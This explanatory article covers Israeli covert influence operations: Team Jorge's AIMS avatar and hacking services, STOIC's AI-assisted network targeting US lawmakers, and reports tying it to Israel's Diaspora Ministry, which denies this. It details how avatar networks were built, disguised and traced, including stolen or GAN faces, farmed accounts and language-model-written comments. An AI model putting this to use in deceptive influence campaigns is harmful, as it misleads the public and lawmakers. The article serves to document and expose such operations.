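# Israeli AI-enabled influence operations: Team Jorge, STOIC and the Diaspora Ministry campaign

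## Team Jorge and the business of covert influence for hire

Several covert online campaigns of the 2020s trace back to Israeli companies that used artificial intelligence to write posts or run fake accounts. The main cases begin with Team Jorge, a disinformation-for-hire group that journalists exposed in 2023. In 2024, Meta and OpenAI traced a network of fake accounts about the Gaza war to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Israel's Diaspora Ministry denies having commissioned that network. Campaigns in 2025 and 2026 relied on AI agents (language models set up to carry out tasks by themselves) or tried to change the answers chatbots give about Israel.

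An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or political decisions. Unlike advertisers and open lobbyists, the people behind it hide who they are. Its basic tool is the avatar, or sock puppet, a fake social media account with an invented identity. A few hundred avatars complaining about a minister on the same afternoon can pass for public opinion, though a single one achieves little.

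Some governments run covert influence operations with their own staff, while others hire private firms, as do parties, companies and rich individuals. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2023), the transcript of a French parliamentary hearing, the editor Sandrine Rigaud cites Oxford Internet Institute research showing that at least 81 countries used organised manipulation on social media in 2020. According to that research, more than half of them hired private firms, 65 of which were identified. *Internet Disinformation Service for Hire*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016), describes a leaked brochure from one early seller, the Indian company Aglaya, which offered to "pollute" search results and social networks for eight to 12 weeks at €2,500 a day.

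Hiring a firm puts somebody else's accounts, computers and staff between the client and the posts. The researcher Samuel Woolley, in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Astroturfing, Twitterbots, Amplification* (2017), called this "an additional layer of disguise". Firms often add further layers by passing jobs to one another, partly so that each can deny knowledge of the whole. Attribution, which means establishing with stated evidence who was behind an operation, therefore involves separate findings about who ran it and who ordered it. Investigators can sometimes identify the operator from the accounts alone, but identifying the client usually takes a contract, a payment record or a person willing to talk.

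### The undercover meetings

In July 2022 Gur Megiddo of the Israeli business paper TheMarker, Omer Benjakob of Haaretz and Frédéric Métézeau of Radio France began posing as consultants whose client, apparently in Chad, wanted an election delayed. A chain of former intelligence officers and communications consultants led them to a man who called himself Jorge. By December they had met his group three times online and once at its unmarked office in Modi'in, some 20 miles from Tel Aviv. They made more than six hours of secret recordings, according to the Guardian's lead report, reprinted by Crypto ID as *Hanan and his unit, which uses the codename “Team Jorge”*. The journalists never bought anything. Chad did postpone its vote, but *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, by OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters that took part in the project, states that the sting did not influence the decision.

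Jorge's real name was Tal Hanan. He had served as an explosives expert in the Israeli special forces and ran a security company, Demoman International. An old email exchange revealed his identity. Alexander Nix was the head of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that later closed after a scandal over Facebook data. In May 2015 he asked a colleague, Brittany Kaiser, for the surname of Jorge from the "Israel black ops co", and she replied with Hanan's name and company.

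*Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) presented the findings on 15 February 2023 for Forbidden Stories, a French nonprofit that continues the work of murdered, jailed or threatened journalists. The findings were part of Story Killers, a wider investigation by about 100 reporters from 30 outlets. Story Killers also covered Percepto International, an Israeli communications company that operated openly but had a less visible sideline in fake journalists and fake charities. Team Jorge had no public presence, and according to Métézeau's testimony it did not exist as a legal entity.

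### How AIMS worked

Hanan's showpiece was AIMS (Advanced Impact Media Solutions), an online platform for creating and running avatars. He had pitched an early version to Cambridge Analytica by 2017, claiming that it could create up to 5,000 bots and had already been used in 17 elections.

In the demonstration, Hanan created an avatar by choosing a nationality and gender from tabs and then matching a picture to a name. He scrolled past Spanish, Russian and Asian faces, chose a white woman and made her British, with the name Sophia Wilde. The software supplied an email address and date of birth. The picture showed a real woman in Leeds and appears to have come from her account on a Russian social network.

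Avatars also needed supporting accounts, because a name and a photograph alone would not withstand much checking. An avatar could have profiles on Twitter, LinkedIn, Facebook, Telegram, Gmail, Instagram and YouTube, with a phone number verified by text message. Some also had bitcoin wallets, Airbnb accounts and Amazon accounts with credit cards. AIMS routed its traffic through household internet connections so that it appeared to come from ordinary users at home.

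The avatars also needed pasts, and theirs were mundane. The Guardian (2023) described one called Canaelan, supposedly from Sheffield, who tweeted about basketball, Taylor Swift, Tottenham Hotspur and the price of a KitKat. His photograph belonged to Tom Van Rooijen, a Dutch journalist who gives school workshops on fake news. A companion tool, the "blogger machine", automatically set up websites with articles for the avatars to link to.

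Hanan told his visitors that AIMS controlled more than 30,000 profiles. Florian Reynaud of Le Monde later told the French inquiry that the claimed figure was 40,000.

At the December meeting, the group demonstrated a new feature that generated text from keywords. The user chose a positive, negative or neutral tone and received posts, comments or articles in any language. Hanan entered "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby" (the surname of Chad's ruling family) and asked for ten negative tweets, which took 12 seconds to generate. One read, "The Chad people have suffered enough under the rule of President Brother Déby."

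This was a modest use of AI by the standards of 2022. Businesses had been able to rent language models that wrote short posts on request since OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, within weeks of the demonstration. None of the published accounts identifies the model behind AIMS. "President Brother Déby" reads as if the program had strung the keywords together, a mistake the better models of the time would seldom have made. The faces were stolen photographs, although faces generated by AI, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), were easy to get by then.

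The rest was ordinary automation run by human operators. Hanan's brother Zohar, whom the group introduced as its chief executive, said one operator could handle about 300 profiles. At that rate, running 30,000 profiles at once would take 100 operators, the total number of people the group claimed to employ.

### Break-ins as a service

Hanan sold access to private accounts as well as avatars. On screen he opened Gmail inboxes, a Google Drive and several Telegram accounts, and offered to read a target's messages or write new ones in the target's name. He said the purpose was to set a politician's allies against each other.

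The reporters could test this claim best because Hanan made a mistake. During the Kenyan presidential campaign of 2022, he sent the message "11" from the Telegram account of an aide to William Ruto, the eventual winner. He meant to erase it but deleted only the sender's copy. A reporter found the recipient and saw the message still on the phone. Celso Correia, Mozambique's agriculture minister, also confirmed that an inbox Hanan had displayed appeared to be his.

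So the access was real, but it is much less certain that Hanan used it to change anything in Kenya. OCCRP judged that the group appeared to have meddled in the election, while Andrzejewski wrote that there was no definitive proof. Nobody has established who hired Hanan.

### What the reporters confirmed and what Hanan claimed

To see the avatars at work, the journalists asked Hanan to push a hashtag of their choosing, #RIP_Emmanuel, which falsely announced the death of an emu that had become an internet celebrity that summer. The journalists told the emu's owner about the hoax. Hanan's accounts spread the rumour, which proved that he controlled accounts that would post on command, but not that they could persuade anyone of anything important.

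The stunt was more useful for tracing other accounts. Reporters started with the hashtag and the avatars visible in Hanan's presentations, then looked for accounts that shared the same links within a short time and seemed automated. They found about 2,000 on Facebook and Twitter, roughly a fifteenth of the smaller total Hanan claimed, and tied them to some 20 campaigns. The remaining accounts may exist. Damien Leloup of Le Monde warned the French inquiry that the search could have missed whole parts of a campaign.

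Many of the campaigns concerned commercial disputes. Others defended Tomás Zerón, a former Mexican official wanted over the investigation into 43 missing students, or attacked a British health agency that was looking into a laboratory's faulty Covid tests. Max Hoppenstedt of Der Spiegel told the development magazine D+C that Team Jorge would work for "pretty much anyone".

In October 2021 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data watchdog, ruled that the government must reveal which companies had won pandemic contracts through a "VIP" lane. Two days later the avatar Canaelan called the ruling politically motivated, and other avatars made false accusations of bribery. The Guardian connected the accounts to AIMS but could not find out who had ordered the attack or why.

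Nigeria's 2015 presidential election is better documented, because dozens of emails leaked. The Guardian (2023) describes Team Jorge and Cambridge Analytica working in parallel to re-elect President Goodluck Jonathan. Cambridge Analytica handled the international press, and Hanan's team was to dig up material on the challenger, Muhammadu Buhari. In 2018, Kaiser told British MPs that Israeli contractors, whom she did not name, came to the London office with documents and a video from inside Buhari's campaign. There is no suggestion that Jonathan knew of any of this.

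Hanan's own account of Nigeria went further. He took credit for a story about women shut out of a polling station and said the resulting scandal had got the vote postponed. The election was delayed by six weeks, officially because of the Boko Haram insurgency, and Hanan had emailed his partners about the delay the day before it was announced. The email is some evidence that he had a good source, but weak evidence that he caused the postponement. He also showed a press cutting about opposition leaders whose phones had jammed on election day. An aide to one of them confirmed the jamming but not who was responsible.

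Hanan's claim of "33 presidential-level campaigns, 27 of which were successful" has no such support. He named no clients, and he had a reason to exaggerate because he believed he was closing a deal. The two elections with solid evidence of his involvement don't suggest a high success rate either. Jonathan lost in Nigeria, and in Kenya the candidate whose aides Hanan had hacked won. In 2015 emails, Cambridge Analytica staff complained that his team had so far delivered "nothing of substance".

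### Prices and results

Hanan told the undercover reporters that he usually charged €15 million for a presidential campaign and would take the short job in Chad for no less than €6 million. Payment could go through a French nongovernmental organisation, a Dubai law firm or Islamic schools. His older quotes are far lower. In a 2015 brochure for Cambridge Analytica, he asked $160,000 for an eight-week first phase, plus $40,000 for travel. Two years later he wanted $400,000 to $600,000 a month for work in Kenya, and Cambridge Analytica replied that this was more than its clients would pay. Aglaya's daily rate comes to €140,000 over eight weeks, close to Hanan's 2015 price, so the €6 million looks more like an opening bid than a market rate. The Guardian report that Crypto ID reprinted also says he may have inflated his fees.

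Leloup testified that some campaigns had little or no effect, and that in many cases the fake accounts interacted with each other without catching the public's interest. According to the security newsletter Risky Business, Team Jorge's priority was making the next sale, and whether the tricks worked was secondary. But Leloup said that campaigns could do considerable damage when they combined avatars with forged documents or an elaborate plan to ruin one person's reputation.

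### After the exposure

Hanan answered the consortium's detailed questions with a single line, "I deny any wrongdoing." His brother Zohar said he had worked according to the law all his life.

Meta removed AIMS-linked accounts in the week of publication, after reporters sent it a sample. It said some of the people behind them had also been behind accounts linked to an Israeli firm it banned in 2019, and were trying to come back. Meta can see account data that journalists cannot, so its statement is a second line of evidence on who ran the avatars. Twitter declined to comment, though Rigaud later testified that Twitter had also closed the accounts.

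The arrests and charges came in France and involved people peripheral to the affair. To prove his reach, Hanan had shown the reporters a clip from the news channel BFM TV in which the presenter Rachid M'Barki warned that sanctions on Russian oligarchs were hurting yacht builders in Monaco. The channel dismissed M'Barki in February 2023. *Story Killers* (Andrzejewski and Peruchon, 2024) reports that he later admitted taking €6,000 to €8,000 in cash from the lobbyist Jean-Pierre Duthion, and that both men faced indictment, along with Nabil Ennasri, a political analyst close to Qatar. It mentions no charge against Hanan. Hanan's avatars had spread M'Barki's clips, but the link between Hanan and Duthion remains unproven. A lobbyist, apparently Duthion, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that he knew neither Team Jorge nor Hanan.

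Métézeau testified in March 2023 that the Israeli police and courts had not reacted, and that a lawyer's formal request to the police had led nowhere. No case against Hanan, in Israel or elsewhere, has since appeared in press coverage up to 2026. Israeli law may partly explain this. It forbids selling hacking services to private buyers, but Reynaud pointed out that influence agencies, unlike spyware makers, need no export licence. Team Jorge also claimed to refuse work inside Israel, which Métézeau attributed to a wish to avoid problems with Israeli law.

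Other firms have continued to sell covert influence services. In September 2026, The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire*, which described an Israeli company that had trained government employees in Angola to run influence operations themselves. During the course, the trainees launched an influence operation under supervision.

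## The STOIC network and how it was exposed

Journalists exposed Team Jorge by getting its leader to talk, whereas the STOIC case began with researchers who noticed strange accounts on social media. Nobody publicly named the firm behind the accounts for almost four months. STOIC, which says it was founded in 2017, offers political marketing and business intelligence. A New York Times story, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), reported that the firm had promoted AI-backed campaigns on LinkedIn and later removed the posts.

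### From odd accounts to a named firm

On 2 February 2024 Marc Owen Jones, who studied online influence campaigns at Hamad bin Khalifa University in Qatar, said he had found "hundreds of sock puppets promoting Israeli propaganda". Al Jazeera's *Pro-Israel online influencing operation has been targeting UNRWA* quotes his posts. The fake accounts were active on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and linked to websites made to look like news outlets. Their main subject was UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Israel had just accused at least a dozen UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the United States and other donors were withholding funding.

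The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, followed on 14 February with *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA*. The report covers more than 130 accounts, 114 of which DFRLab examined closely. Of those, 108 used stock photographs or other publicly available pictures. On 1 February alone, more than 80 accounts posted the same claim about UNRWA over 250 times.

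FakeReporter's *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024), published on 19 March, gave a much larger count. FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, had previously exposed Iranian and Russian networks aimed at Israelis. Nine days later, DFRLab described what looked like a new branch. Some of the accounts attacking UNRWA had begun to promote United Citizens for Canada, a supposed nonprofit that warned Canadians about Islam. DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* counts at least 50 Facebook accounts, 18 Instagram accounts and more than 100 X accounts promoting United Citizens for Canada. DFRLab saw signs of collaboration between the two groups but could not establish a direct connection.

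None of these researchers named an operator. Omer Benjakob of Haaretz, one of the reporters who had met Team Jorge undercover, warned in *Israeli influence operation targets US lawmakers on Hamas-UNRWA* (Benjakob, 2024) that social media analysis alone could not identify who was running or funding such a campaign.

Companies with access to account data could identify who ran the network. Meta named STOIC on 29 May in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI, whose models the operators had been using, named it a day later in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). OpenAI nicknamed the operation Zero Zeno, after the founder of Stoic philosophy and the posts' low engagement. Both companies credited DFRLab's research, and Meta said that reading it had led the company to start its own investigation.

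### How a comment reached a lawmaker's page

The operators first created fake personas to post comments. Many of these avatars introduced themselves by stating an identity, which often did not match their profile picture. Benjakob describes "David Taylor", who wrote as a middle-aged Jewish American man but had a photograph of a young Black man. Another avatar claimed to be an African American man but used a picture of a woman.

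The avatar linked to three supposed outlets. Non-Agenda and UnFold Magazine had websites, while The Moral Alliance at first had only social media pages. Most of the articles on the two websites came from real publications, including CNN, the Guardian and the Jerusalem Post, and were either copied whole or apparently rewritten automatically. Non-Agenda also covered climate change and the Oscars. The researchers thought this was meant to attract readers with no interest in Israel, who would see the political material later.

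On 30 January 2024, all three outlets posted the same screenshot of a Wall Street Journal article about UNRWA. Avatars also raised the subject on politicians' pages. One posted a link to Non-Agenda under a Facebook post by Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman. Such comments repeatedly used the line "Have you seen this?" On X, DFRLab found three accounts that had posted identical text within one minute, in reply to a congressman, a senator and a journalist.

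Other avatars then replied to the first, so that readers would see a conversation. OpenAI found threads on Instagram and X in which its models had generated both the opening post and every reply.

It is less clear how many of the early UNRWA comments were AI-written. The most common one began, "Disturbingly, recent reports show 10% of UNRWA staff have ties to terror groups". Others started with "Shockingly" or "Disturbing reports claim" and continued in much the same way. The comments look like a chatbot's answers to a request for variations, but Meta said only that AI had probably generated some of the network's comments.

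The content was not always invented. The 10% figure came from an Israeli intelligence dossier that major newspapers had reported, and the UN had ended the contracts of nine employees, though several news outlets questioned the evidence. Jones called the posts disinformation, while Benjakob thought the campaign was artificially amplifying real reports. Meta's decision did not depend on who was right, because it removed the network for coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. The Canadian material was cruder. United Citizens for Canada altered images from elsewhere to make them seem Canadian, and four avatars commenting on an old photograph from India claimed to see a Hamas flag that wasn't there.

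### Whom the avatars addressed

FakeReporter studied the period from 1 November 2023 to 6 March 2024. It collected 56,153 tweets from 449 avatars on X, and about 1,140 posts and comments from just under 150 avatars on Facebook, where data was harder to get. A core group of 338 X accounts carried out most of the political activity. Smaller groups posed as Israelis, retweeted or replied. Many of the retweeting and replying accounts were used mostly for commercial material, including a Thai gambling game and cryptocurrency, which suggests that somebody was renting them out.

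Of the politicians the network targeted on X, 85% were Democrats, and 90% of those Democrats were African American. Among the Republicans, 90% were white.

The most frequent target was Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman who already strongly supported Israel. The researchers guessed that the operators wanted to reach the Black readers of his comment section. FakeReporter also thought the operators were trying to give legislators the impression that support for Israel was widespread among Americans.

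The avatars directed much of this effort at the network itself. FakeReporter checked just over half of the accounts the avatars had tagged and excluded the commercial ones. Of the roughly 31,000 mentions that remained, 31% were of the network's own outlets or avatars.

### How far it spread

Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one Group. About 500 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, fewer than 100 had joined the Group, and about 2,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta banned STOIC from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Franklin and colleagues add that automated systems had been disabling many of the accounts before the investigation, and that the operators kept replacing them.

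FakeReporter had put the three fake outlets' following at more than 40,000, at least 15 times Meta's figures. Its total included X, which Meta cannot see and where most of the followers presumably were. Meta also counted each follower of its Pages once, however many Pages that account followed, while a total across outlets and platforms can include the same follower several times. Meta told the New York Times that many of the 40,000 could be bots, and its investigators found that the campaign had apparently bought likes and followers from Vietnam. One Moral Alliance post on Facebook had 448 shares when the page had only one follower.

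OpenAI rated the operation with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 and described in *The Breakout Scale*. Nimmo also wrote the OpenAI report. The scale has six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several platforms but one community, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
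5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI rated Zero Zeno as Category 2. The network was active on several platforms and websites, but OpenAI found no evidence that people outside it had significantly amplified its content. Real Facebook users sometimes replied to its comments, often calling them propaganda. As of 25 April 2024, the Canadian campaign's YouTube channel had posted one video, which had no views.

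The rating measures spread, but spread may not be all that mattered in a campaign aimed at a few dozen politicians. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale works poorly for operations that don't depend on wide exposure. If a congressional aide read 20 similar comments and took them to represent opinion in the district, the rating would not reflect it. There is no evidence that this happened, and the hostile replies under many of the comments would have made it less likely.

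### What OpenAI saw from the inside

Researchers studying social media could see only the finished posts, while OpenAI could see what the operators asked its models to do. The operators used the models to write web articles and comments, and to invent names and biographies to fit a given age, gender and location. They also tried to research Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, but the models refused to supply personal information.

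The requests showed that Gaza was only part of the firm's work. OpenAI sorted the output into six clusters:

- criticism of UNRWA
- warnings about "radical Islamists" in Canada
- accusations that pro-Palestinian protesters at US universities promoted antisemitism and terrorism
- claims that Qatari investment threatened the American way of life
- Hebrew posts praising the Histadrut and its leaders
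- English comments attacking India's ruling party, the BJP, and praising the opposition Congress party

OpenAI stopped some of the Indian activity within 24 hours of its start in May 2024, and the operators seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana. They reused avatars across subjects, so an account that had posted concerns about Islam in Canada might later post about the Indian election. This would fit a company with several clients, though OpenAI named none.

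OpenAI banned the accounts involved and specified in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, 2024) that it had "disrupted the activity, not the company". The campaign was still active on X in early June.

### The technical trail to STOIC

FakeReporter's March report had already linked two of the fake outlets, Non-Agenda and UnFold. The sites had at one time shared an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. This is weak evidence by itself, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one server. But both sites also carried the same Google tag, code that site owners install to measure their visitors. This is stronger evidence, because unrelated owners have little reason to share a tag.

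In late April, the outlets and several avatars began promoting a new site called The Good Samaritan. It had a map of American universities, with green dots for those rated safe for Jewish students and red dots for the rest. FakeReporter traced the site's origins in a second report, *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024), published on 5 June. A description in the page's code contained the phrase "Moral Alliances". A web search for the site's text led to another address, moralalliance.co, and a lookup of its server turned up four more sites.

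One was United Citizens for Canada, the site DFRLab had been unable to link firmly to the rest. Another, Arab Slave Trade, was mostly text copied from Wikipedia and may have been aimed at Black Americans. Serenity Now posed as an anarchist site and argued that true radicals should oppose a Palestinian state because they should oppose all states. The fourth, The Human Fellowship, mentioned the Moral Alliance in several places, apparently because someone had reused the text and forgotten to change the name.

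The operators had also left the new sites' source code exposed through Git, a system programmers use to manage their work. FakeReporter found a reference in the code to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing service, whose username resembled a STOIC executive's name. Two items on that account were public. One was called "stoico_back", and STOIC's web address is stoi.co. The other, "farm_back", contained a basic tool for creating and managing social media users. Both later disappeared from the account. According to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, the profile was no longer accessible by then but still appeared in search results.

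FakeReporter made this connection after Meta had publicly named STOIC, so it was not an independent discovery, and a username can mislead. But the sites' own code led to a STOIC executive's name, a folder named after the firm and a program for running fake accounts, which would be a strange coincidence if STOIC were not involved. The code is also the only evidence about the operator that outsiders could inspect, since Meta and OpenAI named STOIC without publishing what linked it to the accounts. The case that STOIC ran the network is therefore strong, but the code does not show who paid for it. The reports of a $2 million budget from the Diaspora Ministry rest on other evidence.

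Haaretz's *Israel Secretly Targeted American Lawmakers With Gaza War Influence Campaign* (2024) reports that, according to information the newspaper obtained, STOIC had software for profiling audiences and tailoring content to them, and a platform called Ma'acher that could create fake accounts in bulk and run them on several networks at once. Ma'acher sounds much like Team Jorge's AIMS, although no reporter has described seeing Ma'acher in use. STOIC declined Haaretz's repeated requests for comment and did not answer NPR or the New York Times.

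### Accounts older than the war

Many of the avatars' accounts were created before the war they posted about. FakeReporter found that 225 of the core accounts on X dated from September 2023, and that 85% of those were created on a single day, 25 September, 12 days before the Hamas attack. In DFRLab's sample, 111 of 114 accounts dated from 25 or 28 September.

The operators may have bought these accounts ready-made, so the early creation dates do not necessarily mean that someone planned the campaign before the war. Meta thought the operators probably got their replacement accounts on its platforms from account farms, businesses that register accounts in bulk and sell them. The X accounts fit the same pattern. Five of them had the display name Keisha Thompson but usernames such as RodriguezM12319 and RogersDavi97452. X generates such usernames from the name given at registration, so somebody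 had probably registered the accounts under other names and renamed them later. UnFold's own X account also opened on 25 September but did not post until January, so it may have come from the same batch.

STOIC could equally have made the accounts itself and kept them in reserve, particularly if Haaretz is right about Ma'acher. A firm running several campaigns would have use for spare avatars even without a war. The creation dates are good evidence that the accounts belonged together, but they don't reliably show when anyone decided to use them on Gaza.

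### What AI added and what gave the network away

AI mainly helped the operators produce more content. OpenAI listed Zero Zeno among the operations using its models to generate large quantities of short comments. It also found that, across the five operations in its report, the models made fewer language errors than the human operators could have managed. That is useful to an Israeli firm impersonating Americans, though the New York Times still found the language stilted. Jones told CyberScoop that firms could sell such products as cutting-edge technology while ultimately producing "fairly generic content".

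The operators exposed the network through carelessness that had little to do with AI. They posted the same sentences repeatedly, though a language model could have varied the wording. Their replies also ignored the posts they were answering. When Torres posted about fire safety, an avatar replied about Hamas. A comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music.

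The profile pictures were also flawed. Many of the later accounts used images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one program to produce pictures that a second program can't tell from real photographs. These images tend to have flaws such as mismatched earrings, muddled hair and eyes that are always in the same position. Their advantage over stolen photographs is that a reverse image search finds no original. The operators lost much of this advantage by giving several avatars the same face, and sometimes two avatars with the same face replied to the same post. The picture of a Facebook avatar called Lia Reed still had the watermark of the website that generated it.

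In May 2024 Meta's head of threat investigations, Mike Dvilyanski, said in NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI* that AI tools perhaps gave operators more speed or volume but had not really affected Meta's ability to detect their networks. That was a fair assessment of networks at the time, before AI agents could run accounts by themselves, but it does not necessarily apply to later ones. The technology available in 2024 could already vary wording, write relevant replies and generate a new face for every avatar, so a more careful operator would have left researchers with much less evidence to find.

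### Similar networks later in 2024

DFRLab reported two more pro-Israel networks on X that year, each with more than 50 accounts. The one it described in December is more likely to be STOIC's. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* covers accounts that blamed Qatar for the unrest on American campuses in April and May 2024. At least 12 of them promoted The Good Samaritan and three linked to Non-Agenda. A few attacked the BJP in replies to Indian politicians, as STOIC's avatars had done that May. The campaign's main hashtag, #QatarBuysAmerica, was mentioned 289 times in two months.

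Forty-three of the accounts posted for the last time on 28 May. DFRLab connected this with the exposure by Meta and OpenAI, but Meta's report came out the following day. The operators may have stopped because Meta and OpenAI had already begun blocking them, or for an unrelated reason. DFRLab called the accounts' link to STOIC possible but difficult to prove with certainty. The shared websites and the side activity related to India make it likely.

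There is no such evidence for the other network. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X*, published in November, describes avatars that boosted real pro-Israel influencers and sometimes supported Trump's election campaign. These avatars also used GAN images, and some appeared to be hijacked or repurposed accounts, but many influence operations use the same methods. DFRLab said it did not know whether the network was connected to STOIC. The network was more successful than anything researchers had found in the STOIC network. One post by an avatar claiming to be a French-born Canadian in Montreal had more than 1.1 million views.

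## Who ordered the campaign: the reporting on the Diaspora Ministry and its denial

Meta and OpenAI named a firm but no client. On 5 June 2024, a week after Meta's report, the New York Times and Haaretz reported that the client was Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism, which handles the state's ties with Jews abroad. Its minister was Amichai Chikli, of the ruling Likud party. The ministry denies any part in the campaign, and nobody has published a contract or a payment record.

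### What the New York Times reported

According to the Times story, as reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, dozens of Israeli technology start-ups received emails and WhatsApp messages in October 2023, weeks into the war, inviting them to urgent meetings where they could become "digital soldiers" for Israel. Some of the messages came from government officials and others from start-ups and business incubators. The first meeting took place in Tel Aviv in mid-October. Three attendees described it as an informal gathering where Israelis could volunteer their technical skills, and said members of several ministries were present. In recordings of the meetings, speakers told participants that they could be "warriors for Israel" and discussed running "digital campaigns" on the country's behalf.

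Four current and former members of the Diaspora Ministry told the newspaper that the ministry had commissioned a campaign aimed at the United States, set aside about $2 million for it and hired STOIC. One official said other companies might have been hired for further campaigns. The operation reportedly began that October and was still active on X when the story appeared.

The $2 million was a budget, not a confirmed payment. The Times took the figure from a message its reporters had seen. Sheera Frenkel, who reported the story, said in the PBS television interview *NYT* (2024) that internal emails gave a budget of "up to $2 million" and that she did not know how much the ministry had spent. Later retellings described the budget as a payment. Huo (2024) wrote in the NPR story *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* that STOIC was "being paid $2 million".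 It is also unclear whether the whole sum was meant for STOIC.

Social media experts told the Times that this was the first documented case of Israel's government organising a campaign to influence the US government. Covert posting aimed at the wider public had a precedent. Huo recalls that in 2009 a Foreign Ministry official told an Israeli newspaper about a team hired to write pro-Israel messages on social media without having to say whom they worked for. The official gave Americans as an example of the people the team might influence.

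### Haaretz's account and Voices of Israel

Haaretz published an hour after the Times, according to Common Dreams' *Israeli Government Funded Covert Influence Campaign Targeting US Lawmakers* (2024), so it can hardly have based its story on the Times's. It had also been following the network since March. Its sources said the ministry had commissioned the operation but had another party carry it out, for fear that exposure could entangle Israel in a crisis.

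Haaretz traces the decision to a feeling among officials that Israel's public diplomacy, or *hasbara*, had failed online. Israel lacked avatars and other digital tools to answer the many pro-Palestinian posts. The government closed its Public Diplomacy Ministry early in the war, and the Diaspora Ministry took the lead, holding meetings with people and organisations in the field. An organisation that Haaretz does not name then acquired a system for running influence campaigns. Those involved decided to launch at least one campaign that would not be officially attributed to the government.

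The two newspapers agree on who ordered the work and who did it, but their accounts leave unclear whether the ministry hired STOIC directly. The Times reports that the ministry hired STOIC, while Haaretz's "different party" could be STOIC itself or an intermediary that hired it.

One candidate for the job, according to Haaretz, was Voices of Israel, a company the government founded to fight the boycott movement and improve Israel's image abroad. It was first called Kela Shlomo (Solomon's Sling) and later Concert. *‘A Failure by Every Conceivable Parameter’* (Blau, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, describes it as a channel for state money to outside groups, set up in the belief that covert influence works better. In 2018 the government decided to put in 128 million shekels and expected the company to raise the same from donors, but the company raised only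 a fifth of that. A later government allotted it 25 million shekels a year. Responsibility for the company passed from the Strategic Affairs Ministry to the Foreign Ministry and then to Chikli's ministry. Israel's freedom of information law does not cover the company.

After the war began, Voices of Israel was to freeze its earlier campaigns and work on "winning the war over Israel's story", according to a budget document of 1 November 2023 cited in *Israeli Documents Show Expansive Covert U.S. Influence Campaign*, Poulson's investigation with the Guardian. That month Chikli told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Israel should "be on the offensive", especially in the United States. He said 80 programmes were under way and would work "in the 'Concert' way". Poulson found that Chikli oversaw at least 32 million shekels (about $8.6 million) in advocacy spending between October and May.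 A $2 million campaign would equal almost a quarter of that, so it would have been a major project for the ministry.

None of this shows that Voices of Israel handled the STOIC work, and the company told Haaretz that it had no link to the campaign. It later told Blau that it had never taken part in, supported or assisted any project designed to target American legislators. It added that a steering committee headed by the ministry's director general had approved all its projects, and that the ministry had proposed some of them as urgent. If that is right, the ministry could not blame the company for acting alone.

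By then, talks between the two on continuing their partnership, held from early 2024, had failed, and the ministry had ended the contract. That makes Voices of Israel a less likely channel for a network that was still promoting new websites at the end of April, though it could have passed on money earlier. Avi Cohen-Scali, the ministry's director general, told Blau that "the ministry funded some problematic projects" and that Concert had not taken the necessary care. The article places this remark next to its account of the campaign against lawmakers, but Cohen-Scali mentions neither that campaign nor STOIC, so the remark is not an admission.

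### The denials

The ministry told the Times that it had no involvement in the campaign and no connection to STOIC. The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers* quotes the ministry as calling the Times's claims "baseless". Israel's embassy in Ottawa relayed the fullest denial, which appeared in a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM. It said that the ministry and Voices of Israel "categorically deny any involvement in disinformation campaigns" and that neither had "any connection or collaborative activities with the company STOIC".

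Chikli, the minister, responded more angrily. In a Hebrew post on X, he called the Times reporter "fake" and the story "absolute lies whose purpose is harming Israel", according to Stoll in *‘Absolute Lies’*. Huo reports that Chikli also accused FakeReporter of slandering Israeli soldiers and the state. STOIC did not comment.

Someone who paid for such a campaign could sincerely deny spreading disinformation, because most of the posts Frenkel saw used fake personas to repeat real news reports or claims that were likely true. But the ministry's denial of any connection with STOIC contradicts the Times. That denial could be consistent with Haaretz's account if an intermediary hired STOIC, but the ministry's broader denial that it was involved at all contradicts Haaretz too.

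Two pro-Israel outlets attacked the Times story. In the Algemeiner, Stoll objected to the words "secretive" and "covert" because the ministry had published a request for proposals to advance digital initiatives. A public tender would show that the ministry was buying digital work, but not that the resulting accounts disclosed who was behind them, and STOIC's accounts did not. The argument is also hard to square with the minister's denial, since Stoll goes on to defend the government's right to mobilise support on social media.

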